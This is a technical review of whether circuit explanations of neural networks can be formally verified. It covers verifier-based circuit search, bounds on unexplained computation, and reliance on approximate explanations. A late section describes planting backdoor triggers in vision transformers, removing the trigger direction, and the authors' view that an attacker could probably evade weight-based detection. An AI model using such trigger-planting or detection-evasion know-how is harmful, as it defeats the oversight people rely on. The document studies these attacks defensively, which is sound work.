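Hadad and colleagues also offer a guarantee that fixes the image and varies the replacement activations. The circuit processes an image x, and the parts outside the circuit take their activations from a copy of the full model that processes a donor image z from the region. The verifier must prove that, for every z in the region, the circuit's logit stays within δ of the full model's logit for x. Stacking three networks lets the verifier prove both guarantees together.

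In the experiments, every donor is a slightly altered copy of x, which weakens the guarantee about donors. The activations from such a donor carry nearly the same information as the originals, so the parts outside the circuit still contribute most of what they normally do. If the region shrank to x alone, even a circuit with no components would pass. In one run, the combined test accepted an empty circuit, which the researchers excluded from their results.

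### Removing parts under a proof

The search starts with the whole network and works backwards from the last layer. At each component, the verifier tries to prove that the guarantee would still hold without it. The search removes the component if the proof succeeds and keeps it otherwise. The final circuit therefore comes with a proof of the guarantee, but it may be larger than necessary because the verifier may run out of time before proving that a removal is safe.

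Hadad and colleagues distinguish four senses in which a circuit can be as small as possible. A slightly adapted version of their toy example illustrates them. The network has two inputs, a and b, which are each 0 or 1. Its output is 1 if an odd number of its six components are on:

- P is on when b is 1.
- Q1 and Q2 are both on when a is 1.
- R1 and R2 are both on when a and b differ.
- S is never on.

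The two Qs cancel and so do the two Rs, so the output always equals b.

| Kind of circuit | Requirement, besides being faithful | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | P, Q1, Q2 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | Q1, R1 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | P |

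Although P alone would be enough, the one-at-a-time search keeps five components here. After it removes S, removing any one of those five changes the output.

It gets stuck because a faithful circuit can stop being faithful when parts are added. P alone gives the right output, P and Q1 together give the wrong one, and adding Q2 corrects it. Something similar could happen in an image classifier if one channel raised the cat logit in response to fur and another lowered it by the same amount. A circuit would match the model if it included both channels or neither, but not if it included only one.

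Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen under three conditions. The first two are that the test combines both guarantees and that the region that supplies donors contains the region of images. When a component joins the circuit, its activation changes from the donor's value to the value for the image being processed. That image is itself a permitted donor, so the proof for the smaller circuit should already have covered this value. The third condition is that activations taken from different donors could all occur together on a single image in the region. This is a strong assumption for a real network, where two channels might always be active together. If all three conditions hold, one pass of the search gives a subset-minimal circuit.

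Finding the smallest possible circuit takes more work. Under the same conditions, if removing a group of components from the full network breaks faithfulness, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of that group. The smallest set with a member from every such group is therefore the smallest faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues tested groups of up to three neurons for 50 MNIST images, which took thousands of verifier runs per image. Testing only small groups gives a lower limit on the size of the smallest faithful circuit. Some circuits from the simple search matched this limit, so they were the smallest possible.

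### What the proofs found

The main experiments compared this search with one that tests each removal only on the original images. The networks classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), or produce a control signal for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of a runway (TaxiNet). Each circuit covers three images, all from one class in the classification tasks. The region consists of a cube around each image, and the radius is the most that any pixel may change.

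| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components in network | 34 neurons | 72 filters | 48 filters | 8 filters |
| Radius | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Tolerance | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.92 |
| Size of sampled circuit | 12.6 | 16.5 | 28.9 | 5.8 |
| Sampled circuits that hold across the region | 19.2% | 46.5% | 27.6% | 9.5% |
| Size of proved circuit | 15.8 | 19.2 | 29.6 | 6.8 |
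| Time to find proved circuit | 612 s | 2,971 s | 991 s | 180 s |

All the proved circuits hold across the region, but the search took about ten minutes per circuit on MNIST and nearly 50 minutes on CIFAR-10. Sampling took 0.3 seconds per circuit on MNIST.

Most sampled circuits failed somewhere in the region. A circuit counts as failing if it fails on even one image, so the percentages don't show how common failures are within the region.

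On MNIST, the average proved circuit had 4.1 neurons that were left out of the sampled circuit as unnecessary, while the sampled circuit had 0.8 that the proved one lacked. Apparently, a neuron can seem unnecessary on three images but be needed on nearly identical copies of them. In one CIFAR-10 example, the alterations to a picture of a bird were concentrated below the bird. The proved circuit included an extra first-layer filter that, unlike the other three, responded strongly and positively in that area. Hadad and colleagues suggest that this may explain the circuit's stability, but they did not test it.

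### How much the tolerance allows

A tolerance of 2.0 is generous. If only the correct class's logit changes, a shift of 2.0 changes its odds against any other class by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Suppose that for an image of a 3, the full model's logits are 5.0 for class 3 and 4.0 for class 8. The circuit could lower the logit for 3 to 3.2 and still satisfy the guarantee, but if the logit for 8 stayed the same, 8 would rank above 3. The guarantee also doesn't limit the other nine logits, so the circuit could rank a wrong class first even if it reproduced the correct class's logit exactly.

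One of two further tests on MNIST required the correct class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. Proved circuits needed 12.0 neurons for this, while 73.0% of sampled circuits, which averaged 5.2 neurons, also met this requirement. The result is encouraging, but the test ignores the other eight classes.

The other required all ten logits to stay within 4.0 of the full model's, a tolerance twice as large. This is the closest of the three to a bound on the whole residual, but the proved circuits needed 28.1 of the network's 34 neurons. Part of the increase probably comes from having to keep the output neurons for the other nine classes, which don't matter when only one logit counts.

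Tests of the replacement activations used tighter tolerances. With a tolerance of 0.5 on MNIST, 58.0% of circuits found by zero ablation held for every donor in the region, as did 55.7% of those found by mean ablation. The proved circuits had 17.0 neurons, compared with 20.0 for zero ablation and 19.2 for mean ablation, probably because nearby donors supply much of the missing information. Halving the radius to 0.005 reduced the proved circuits to 11.3 neurons, and raising it to 0.05 increased them to 23.2. On CIFAR-10, with a tolerance of 0.1 and a radius of 0.03, the proved circuits kept 65.6 of the 72 filters and took about 90 minutes each to find.

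### Bounding the difference layer by layer

The two stacked halves do nearly the same calculation, but a general-purpose verifier makes limited use of the similarity. Slack builds up separately in each half, as in the range from −0.6 to 0.62. *ReluDiff* (2020) avoids much of this with *differential verification*, which bounds the difference between two networks at every layer instead of only at the end. It was designed partly to compare a network with a compressed copy.

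Let x be a layer's activations in the full network, y the activations in the pruned copy, and Δ = x − y. If the next layer has weights W₁ in the full network and W₂ in the copy, the difference between their totals is

W₁x − W₂y = W₁Δ + (W₁ − W₂)y.

Here W₁Δ carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and (W₁ − W₂)y adds the effect of the weights deleted in this layer. ReLU can't make the difference larger, since two numbers that are 0.3 apart are at most 0.3 apart after it sets negative values to zero.

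For example, suppose a neuron computes 2a + 0.1b, and the copy deletes the weight of 0.1. Because of earlier pruning, a is up to 0.02 higher in the full network than in the copy, while b is the same in both and lies between 0 and 1. The neuron's value then differs between the two networks by at most 2 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.14. This bound holds however widely a varies across the region. Computing the neuron's range in each network separately and subtracting would give a bound that widens with the range of a.

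*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) tightened these bounds. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeryDiff, a tool that also records how the difference depends on the input. On pruned MNIST networks, VeryDiff proved that the two networks' outputs stay close in 352 cases, compared with 175 for α,β-CROWN, the general-purpose verifier that Hadad and colleagues used for their circuits. VeryDiff proved about 15 times as many cases with difference tracking as without it. However, α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples, 110 to VeryDiff's 62.

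These tools might make circuit proofs faster, but the advantage could be smaller than on ordinary pruned networks. Teuber and colleagues warn that the advantage may shrink as the weights differ more and slack from ReLU accumulates. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) recommends differential verification for networks with the same architecture and similar weights. A circuit that keeps half of the neurons is much less similar to its model than a lightly pruned copy. Apparently nobody has tried difference tracking in a search for vision circuits.

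### Proving that the answer stays the same

Tracking the differences between two networks helps to prove that their logits stay close, but Teuber and colleagues found that it slowed down proofs that the networks always choose the same class. A bound on the change in the margin guarantees agreement only where the original network's margin is larger than the bound, so it doesn't rule out a different answer on an image where the original's top two classes nearly tie.

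They therefore propose to require agreement only where the original network is confident. If the top class has probability p, every other class has a probability of at most 1 − p. The ratio of two classes' probabilities is e raised to the difference between their logits, so

margin ≥ ln(p / (1 − p)).

At 90% confidence, the margin is at least ln 9, or about 2.2. If the residual changes the margin by less than 2.2 on every image in the region, the circuit must agree with the model wherever the model's confidence is at least 90%. By the same calculation, a tolerance of 4.0 on every logit allows the margin to change by up to 8, which guarantees agreement only for predictions with more than about 99.97% confidence.

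Excluding uncertain predictions makes larger regions practical. Teuber and colleagues tested this on networks that classify sprays of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, using regions measured in standard deviations of the inputs. VeryDiff proved 77 cases, while α,β-CROWN proved 18. These networks don't process images, but the same kind of guarantee could apply to a vision circuit.

Similar methods can bound the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder, though the evidence so far comes from language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) bounds this error for GPT-2 over regions meant to include rewordings of a sentence. Retraining one autoencoder with verification in mind lowered the proved bound by about 90%. The proofs cover one layer at a time because verifiers can't yet handle the whole model. Chaining them together would require larger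 regions, about five times larger at the layer with the retrained autoencoder.

### From small cubes to photographs

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, a radius of 0.01 is about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The CIFAR-10 radius of 0.015 is just under four steps, and Hadad and colleagues describe the altered pictures as almost indistinguishable from the originals. The traffic-sign radius of 0.001 is about a quarter of a step, so an ordinary image file could not store any picture in that region except the original.

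Everyday changes to an image are much larger. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change the pixels along a sharp edge by most of the brightness range. Brightening a picture by 5% of the range is a change more than three times the CIFAR-10 radius. Thickening the stroke of a handwritten digit turns some black pixels white, a change about 100 times the MNIST radius. A proof about one video frame of a bird may therefore not cover the next frame, let alone a picture of another bird.

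Larger cubes quickly require larger circuits and more computation. At a radius of 0.05 on MNIST, still a faint change, none of the sampled circuits held. The proved circuits grew to 28.8 of 34 neurons, and each took about 28 minutes to find. Using more cubes wouldn't help much, because a new photograph would almost never fall inside a small cube around an old one. Hadad and colleagues also found a separate circuit for each set of three images, so their proofs don't combine into a guarantee for one circuit.

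A region could also consist of every version of a single photograph with overall brightness between half and one and a half times the original. This region would include changes that people can easily see, but only one number varies, compared with 3,072 in a cube around a CIFAR-10 picture, so it should be much easier to split into manageable pieces. The definition that Hadad and colleagues use allows such regions, but their experiments include only cubes.

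At the other extreme, a proof could cover every possible input. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) proves properties of this kind for one network on pairs of similar inputs, ignoring low-confidence predictions. It reports that earlier tools for global proofs handled at most tens of neurons, while tools for small regions handle thousands. The paper's own tool scales to networks with 500 ReLU neurons and up to 561 inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and a typical ImageNet classifier takes about 150,000 numbers as input. A global proof would also have to cover all the images that look like static, which vastly outnumber photographs. Excluding them would require a precise definition of a natural image, and no standard one exists.

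Network size is another obstacle. Hadad and colleagues report that the best verifiers can handle models with around a million parameters, but that transformers remain difficult. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, and a circuit proof requires stacking at least two copies of the network.

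## Why do worst-case bounds grow so loose?

A proof about a whole network has to follow each small error in an explanation through every later layer. Suppose the explanation of each layer is off by at most e, and a layer can make a difference in its input at most K times larger. After the first layer, the error is at most e. The second layer can multiply this by K and adds an error of its own, which gives e + Ke. After n layers, the error is at most

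e(1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

With e = 0.01 and K = 3, the bound after each of five layers is 0.01, 0.04, 0.13, 0.40 and 1.21. An error of 1.21 in the logits could change many predictions, even though the explanation of each layer is nearly exact. After ten layers, the bound is 295. If K were 0.5, the bound would never exceed 0.02, so K matters much more than e.

The real error is usually far smaller than the bound, which it reaches only if it always points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose each layer has 100 perpendicular directions, and it triples one of them and halves the other 99, so K is 3. On average, a layer multiplies the squared length of an error in a random direction by (9 + 99 × 0.25) / 100, or about 0.34, so the error typically shrinks. If the errors keep pointing in random, unrelated directions, their squares add, and the typical error after five layers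 is about 0.012, a hundredth of the bound.

The eigenvalue bound for a single bilinear layer was loose for a similar reason, but stacking layers multiplies the slack. Proving a bound closer to 0.012 would require showing that the errors miss the stretched direction at every layer, which depends on how the layers interact.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

The clearest measurement of this problem comes from a tiny transformer, not an image classifier. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 copies of a network that takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. The network has one attention head and no MLP block. It has only 64⁴ possible inputs (about 17 million), so the researchers could compute the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the copies, and compare their bounds with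 it.

They also understood the network well. The attention head gives each number a score, and a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one. The head then copies whatever it attends to, so the output is usually the largest number. This explanation leaves out the small effects of the order of the numbers and of a direct path from the last number to the output.

To get a guarantee from this explanation, Gross and colleagues use *pessimal ablation*, which replaces the unexplained parts with whichever values hurt performance most, rather than with zeros or averages. If the answer is still right, it must also be right with the real values, because they can't be worse.

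As with the eigenvalue bound, an input passes only if the margin from the explained parts is larger than the most the unexplained parts could subtract from it. The proved accuracy is the share of inputs that pass.

### Shorter proofs, weaker bounds

Running the network on every input is also a proof, but a very long one. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound. They also count its *unexplained dimensions*, the free numbers that must be looked up because the explanation doesn't determine them. Brute force treats the network as a table with 64 logits for each of 17 million inputs, which gives about a billion unexplained dimensions.

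| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 1.1 billion | 99.92% |
| Checks combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Checks combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Same, without matching shared inputs | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |
| Also simplifies the direct path | 2 million | 8,000 | 63.3% |
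| Same, using singular values alone | 2 million | 8,000 | 0.0003% |

The proof that checks combinations of three numbers relies on attention taking a weighted average. If the network is right on a set of simpler sequences, each with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the sequences that mix them. The next proof considers only two numbers at a time. It groups all the numbers that are far enough below the largest and assumes the worst case for them. It also counts some sequences as wrong without examining them, because they contain another number too close to the largest. Part of the drop to 70.2% therefore comes from skipped cases rather than growing errors.

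The fourth row shows the effect of taking worst cases separately, which also loosens bounds when a verifier treats a model and its circuit independently. Here, two parts of the network may largely cancel because both depend on the same number in the sequence, but the minimum for each part can occur at a different number. Gross and colleagues move the average effect of one part into the other before taking the minimum, so most of the cancellation happens first. Without this step, the bound falls by half.

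The last row is nearly useless, since it guarantees only about 57 of the 17 million inputs.

Shorter proofs are still useful because brute force soon becomes impossible as the task grows. With 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The three-number proof took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy. Checking every possible photograph is even less feasible, so a proof about all the images a classifier might receive would have to be shorter than brute force.

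Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely. A loose bound therefore results partly from gaps in the explanation and partly from keeping the proof short.

### Why ordinary ablation looks so much better

When Gross and colleagues zeroed the part of the attention scores that depends on order, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, so by this test that part doesn't improve accuracy.

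The order effect's entries average about 0.31 in size, whereas moving up by one number raises the attention score by about 1.24. A worst-case proof has to allow for the order effect adding 0.31 to the second-largest number's score and subtracting 0.31 from the largest number's on the same input. This would halve the score difference between neighbouring numbers, and the largest would get only 1.9 times as much attention as the next, instead of 3.4 times.

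The two results are compatible because zero ablation measures average accuracy for one replacement value, while the proof covers every value the part could take. A vision circuit could likewise match its model almost perfectly under zero or mean ablation and still have a very weak guarantee.

### Errors with no structure

The largest errors came from the attention scores, which the network computes by multiplying four matrices. Any matrix can be split into patterns, each with a *singular value* that measures how much the matrix stretches an input along that pattern. The combined attention matrix has one dominant pattern, whose singular value is about 620 times the next largest. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each of the four matrices. The remainder looked like noise, and they call this kind of error *structureless*.

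Only differences between attention scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged. In one network, the noise changed the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. The table compares this with the bounds from several methods. Scores are measured before the network divides them by √32, and on this scale moving up by one number changes the score by about 7.

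| Method | Largest difference | Equivalent in numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying out the noise exactly | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Row differences, with more patterns removed first | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Product of the four largest singular values | 43 | 6 |
| Row differences at every step | 97 | 14 |
| Product of the four matrices' overall sizes | 2,732 | 390 |

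The largest singular values of the four noise matrices are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, and they play the same role as K in the five-layer example. Their product is about 30, and taking the difference between two scores multiplies this by √2, which gives the bound of 43. The noise could reach this bound only if each matrix's most-stretched output pointed in the direction that the next matrix stretches most.

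The bound of 2,732 measures each matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This is quick to compute, but it treats all of a matrix's stretching as if it happened in one direction. The resulting bound is useless because it allows noise equivalent to 390 steps when the numbers span only 63, so the noise could make the network attend to 0 instead of 63.

Multiplying out the matrices shows that the noise mostly doesn't line up, but a shorter proof is meant to avoid that calculation. The alternative is to find a reason why the noise doesn't line up. Gross and colleagues speculate that, in many networks, no such reason is short enough for a person to understand.

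The small weights of an image classifier could pose the same problem. Deleting many of them may barely change accuracy, but if they have no describable pattern, we have to assume in a proof that their effects all combine in the most harmful way.

### Tracking differences instead of sizes

The *row differences* in the table give tighter bounds because they exclude anything that changes all the scores equally. Suppose the noise has components 0.5 and 0.2, which multiply the matrix rows (10.1, 10.0) and (3.0, 3.3). Adding the results gives outputs of 5.65 and 5.66, which differ by 0.01. A bound from the matrix's largest singular value allows a difference of about 11, because the entries are large. The entries within each row differ by only 0.1 and 0.3, so the row-difference bound is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.11.

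This bound is about a hundred times tighter, but still 11 times the real difference. In this example, the effects of the two rows partly cancel, but the bound must cover the case where they add up.

### Proofs for modular addition and permutations

Cancellation also limited a later proof for a network with an MLP block. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks that add numbers modulo 59, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. They found that the neurons approximate the area under a curve, each contributing one rectangle.

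In the main network, the approximation's actual error was 3% to 5% of the area's typical size. The proved bounds were 48% to 70%, or 11 to 16 times larger. The proof treats the curve as if it always moved away from the top of each rectangle at its steepest possible slope, in the direction that increases the error. Some rectangles actually cover too much area and their neighbours too little, so their errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues know about this cancellation but don't know how to calculate it efficiently.

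Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, got much tighter results for some of their networks, which combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate its margin. The explanation is symmetric, so the margin is the same for every input and one run is enough.
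3. Bound how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones.
4. Count an input as correct if the margin is larger than this distance.

The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks and ran about three times faster than brute force. For roughly half of the networks, it guaranteed nothing. Many of these did not match the explanation, for example because they lacked some of the terms it requires, so the failed proofs revealed real gaps in the researchers' understanding.

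An older explanation of the same networks gave a bound of 0% every time, although it had correctly described some properties of individual neurons. Wu and colleagues caution that the 0% bound is only weak evidence against the explanation, because they may have made needlessly pessimistic choices when turning it into a proof. A tight bound is much better evidence for an explanation than a loose one is against it. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider such proofs a promising way to compare explanations, partly because the proofs reflect both accuracy and simplicity.

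These proofs all concern algorithmic tasks, in which a simple rule gives the right answer and one can list every input. A bound on an image classifier's overall accuracy would require a formal definition of a natural image and a formal rule for labelling each one, and we have neither. A region guarantee doesn't require them.

### Treating the unexplained part as random

Gross and colleagues suggest estimating what typically happens instead of bounding the worst case. The Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of AI alignment, has worked on this approach since 2022, when *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu) proposed treating quantities as unrelated unless there is a known connection between them.

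Suppose a circuit favours dog over cat by 2.0, and 100 unexplained terms can each change this margin by up to 0.05. In the worst case, they all push toward cat and change the margin by 5.0, so there is no guarantee that the full model answers dog. But if each term is 0.05 in size with an independent random sign, their sum is typically about 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. The answer then changes only if the sum is at least four times its typical size toward cat, which happens in about one in 30,000 images.

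The terms may not be independent, although the average-case estimate assumes they are. If they all respond to grass, they could all favour cat whenever a dog stands on a lawn, and the estimate would be badly wrong for an ordinary kind of photograph. Someone could also search for an image that makes them all favour the same class. Unlike an average-case estimate, a worst-case proof covers both possibilities.

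The calculation is harder when the terms pass through several layers. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) follow the distribution of activations from layer to layer without running any inputs. They track average activations, relationships between pairs of neurons and, in versions that need more compute, relationships among three or four neurons. They assume higher-order relationships are zero, apart from a few corrections.

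For random ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with the same amount of compute when there were two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less when there were four. With eight, the version that tracked the most relationships did worse than sampling. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says the methods "break down as the depth grows".

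The method is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events, which test sets tend to miss. Using about as much compute as testing 5,695 inputs, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. A similar estimate for a vision circuit could reveal rare disagreements between the circuit and the full model.

The theoretical results apply only to networks with random weights. They limit the error averaged over many such networks, so the error for any particular network could be larger. Training also creates connections between neurons that the method would wrongly treat as absent. The evidence from trained networks is mixed. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about small language models, reports that estimates based on a model's internals beat simple sampling but lost to the best methods that only run the model.

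The nearest precedent for images that Wu and colleagues mention is work from 2022, which used a simpler version of the method to train small models on tasks such as MNIST. That version tracks only averages and pairwise relationships, and it doesn't give a proven bound on what an explanation leaves out.

To handle trained networks, Wu and colleagues suggest dividing the weights into a structured part, shaped by training, and a random part, though they leave the details to future work. This resembles the division between a circuit and its residual. The structured part would need an explanation, while the random part would need only a statistical description.

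Even very small trained networks are still hard to understand. Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The researchers think they more or less understand one with 32 parameters, but despite substantial effort they don't understand one with 432. They know approximately what several of its neurons compute, but not how to account for the approximation error, which grows as the neurons become more complex.

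## When is an approximate explanation good enough to rely on?

Nobody can yet prove a tight bound on the residual of a full-sized image classifier, so anyone who relies on an explanation of such a model has to accept some unexplained computation. How much they can accept depends on their purpose. A researcher who wants to know why a classifier labelled a photograph of a dog as a cat can compute the residual for that photograph. Ruling out hidden behaviour is much harder, because it depends on images nobody has looked at.

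| Use | Requirement for the residual | Way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the effect of an edit | It barely changes after the edit | Make the edit and measure |
| Debug a known error | It contributes little to the wrong answer | Compute it for that image |
| Forecast behaviour on a new kind of image | It stays small on those images | Test a sample, if one exists |
| Rule out hidden behaviour | It can't change the answer on any image someone might supply | A proof, or a search that misses nothing |

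### Edits and known errors

When a researcher edits a network, the size of the residual matters less than how much it changes:

change in f(x) = change in f_C(x) + change in r(x)

Suppose a circuit for freight cars includes a graffiti feature, and a researcher predicts that removing it will lower the freight-car logit by 2.0. A residual of 3.0 doesn't affect the accuracy of this prediction if it stays at 3.0 after the removal. But if a feature outside the circuit becomes more active once the graffiti feature is gone, the residual might rise to 4.5, and the logit would fall by only 0.5. Researchers who study language models call this compensation *self-repair*.

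This requirement is the easiest of the four to check, since the researcher can make the edit and see the result. Żukowska and colleagues made OpenCLIP much harder to mislead with written text while leaving most of the model unexplained. A good circuit can still be a poor guide to where to edit. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) mentions earlier work on language models in which the parts with the largest causal effect on a stored fact were not always the best ones to edit.

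Debugging a known error needs slightly more, because a circuit can reproduce a mistake without explaining most of it. Suppose the full model gives a photograph of a dog logits of 2.9 for cat and 2.4 for dog, and the circuit gives it 2.7 and 2.5. Both classify the photograph as a cat, but the circuit accounts for only 0.2 of the 0.5 margin. A repair that adds 0.3 to the dog logit would correct the circuit, but the full model would still favor cat by 2.9 to 2.7. The researcher would at least discover this by trying the repair on the full model.

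### New kinds of image

Forecasting is riskier because an explanation may fit only the kind of image that researchers used to find it. On photographs with unusual contexts and poses, the circuits that Anani and colleagues tested were right far more often than the full network, so a forecast of the network's accuracy based on them would have been much too high.

The most controlled experiment on this problem uses language models, and there seems to be no equivalent for vision. Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket. Its second attention layer does this by comparing vectors that encode, among other things, each bracket's nesting depth.

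The researchers reduced these lists to as few as four dimensions, a common first step in explaining an attention head. On new sequences with an arrangement of opening and closing brackets seen in training, the simplified model made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

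The simplified lists seem to capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but to lose finer distinctions. The coarse features are enough for easy sequences, but an eight-dimensional version did badly on some sequences where the original succeeded. These were at depths 11 and 12, just beyond the training range.

Simplification can also make a model look better than it is. In another test, Friedman and colleagues made the layer put all its attention on the highest-scoring bracket. This version closely matched the original except on sequences nested more deeply than those in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better.

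Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The worst case was an attention head that helps copy names from earlier in a function. Simplifying it alone reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in other programming languages. But there was no clear gap on Java functions with deeper nesting, so unfamiliar inputs don't always reveal a simplification's errors. The experiments changed one component at a time, and they expect that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger failures.

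Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but it wouldn't solve the problem entirely, because a feature can account for little of the variation in the activations and still be essential on rare inputs. Friedman and colleagues see a parallel with the pruned vision models that Hooker and colleagues studied, which lost the most accuracy on images that people also found hard.

Explanations are also hard to rely on for forecasting, because they would be most valuable for kinds of image that nobody has collected, where they cannot be tested. If a researcher wants to know how a classifier will handle photographs taken at night and already has some, running the classifier on them is simpler than consulting an explanation.

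### A planted trigger

An approximate explanation is hardest to rely on for ruling out behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden. In a *backdoor attack*, the attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The classifier learns to predict that class whenever the trigger is present and otherwise behaves normally.

Suppose an image classifier has a backdoor, and an explanation covers everything in the classifier except the part that detects the trigger. If the trigger occurs in one photograph in a million and adds 20 to the logit of the attacker's chosen class, the average residual for that logit is 0.00002. A test set of 10,000 photographs would almost certainly not include the trigger. But the attacker can put it on every image they submit, so its rarity in ordinary photographs doesn't limit the harm.

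Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, measured how separate a trigger can be from the rest of a network's work. They took vision transformers that other researchers had trained on data in which 1%, 5% or 10% of the images carried a trigger. They ran each model on pairs of images, identical except for the trigger, and averaged the differences in activations. This gave a single direction, r̂, for the trigger. Then they removed that direction from every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

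W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

If r̂ has length 1, this deletes the part of the matrix's output that points along r̂ and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if r̂ is (1, 0), an output of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

The table gives averages for models on which the attack originally worked at least 90% of the time. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and Tiny ImageNet has 200.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
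|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 12 | 13 | 8 |
| Accuracy on clean images, before | 95.4% | 78.6% | 70.7% |
| Accuracy on clean images, after | 93.9% | 78.0% | 70.4% |
| Attack success, before | 97.6% | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| Attack success, after | 0.3% | 15.9% | 1.3% |

We can treat the edited network as an explanation that omits the deleted direction. On clean images, this explanation recovers 98.2% of the accuracy above chance for CIFAR-10 and 99.6% for Tiny ImageNet. Few of the circuits in earlier sections score as well. But the deleted direction determines the original network's answer on nearly every image with a trigger.

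The figure for CIFAR-100 is higher because the edit failed to remove one kind of attack, which blends a faint picture into the whole image. The success rate of every other attack fell below 5%.

Karayalçin and colleagues needed to know the trigger to find its direction, and they say a real defender can't count on knowing it. They also tried to detect backdoors from the weights alone, by looking for a class whose output direction lines up unusually well with the weights of early layers. This check takes about a minute per model. It easily detected two attacks that make subtle changes across the image, but did not work at all when the trigger was a visible patch. They say an attacker who controlled the training could probably evade it.

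Searching for small harmful changes to an image also finds only some triggers. The researchers altered clean images by up to 8 brightness steps per pixel to cause errors. In the two subtle attacks, the alterations that produced the attacker's class moved the activations towards the trigger direction. This didn't happen with visible patches, probably because such small changes can't imitate a patch.

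A proof would also have to cover the right kind of change. The small cubes that Hadad and colleagues used contain no image with a sticker on it, because a sticker changes a few pixels by a lot. One could instead let a square of 3×3 pixels take any colours, which varies only 27 numbers, and repeat the proof for each of the 900 positions in a CIFAR-10 image. This might be feasible for a small network, but it would not cover a trigger that slightly warps the whole picture.

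### How large and how orderly is the residual?

Experiments could settle some of the disagreement about relying on explanations. In the 2023 debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the sceptics argued that existing explanations of language models recover far too little performance. They also distrusted the usual scale. GPT-2 small, a weak model from 2019, gets most of the way from an ablated model to GPT-4, so an explanation could score well without explaining anything that makes GPT-4 capable. One sceptic roughly estimated that explaining less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would leave a model no better than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and therefore wanted about 99%.

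The argument also applies to vision. ResNet-50 is about 76.1% accurate on ImageNet, and the much smaller MobileNet is 72.0% accurate, which is 94.6% of ResNet-50's above-chance accuracy. An explanation that recovers 95% of ResNet-50's above-chance accuracy may therefore leave out almost everything that makes ResNet-50 more accurate than MobileNet.

The field's defender in the debate replied that the gist of a mechanism can be useful, and that ablation itself hurts performance by putting a network into unfamiliar states. If so, some of the lost performance comes from the ablation rather than from gaps in the explanation. A sceptic saw no reason to blame the ablation when the explanation might simply be wrong. The defender has a point, at least in vision, because resetting the normalisation in some pruned classifiers recovered most of their lost accuracy without restoring any weights. But the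 defender also thought that ruling out a deceptive feature by listing every feature in a model would need a figure of something like 99.9%. Even that could be too low if it is an average over ordinary inputs, as the trigger example shows.

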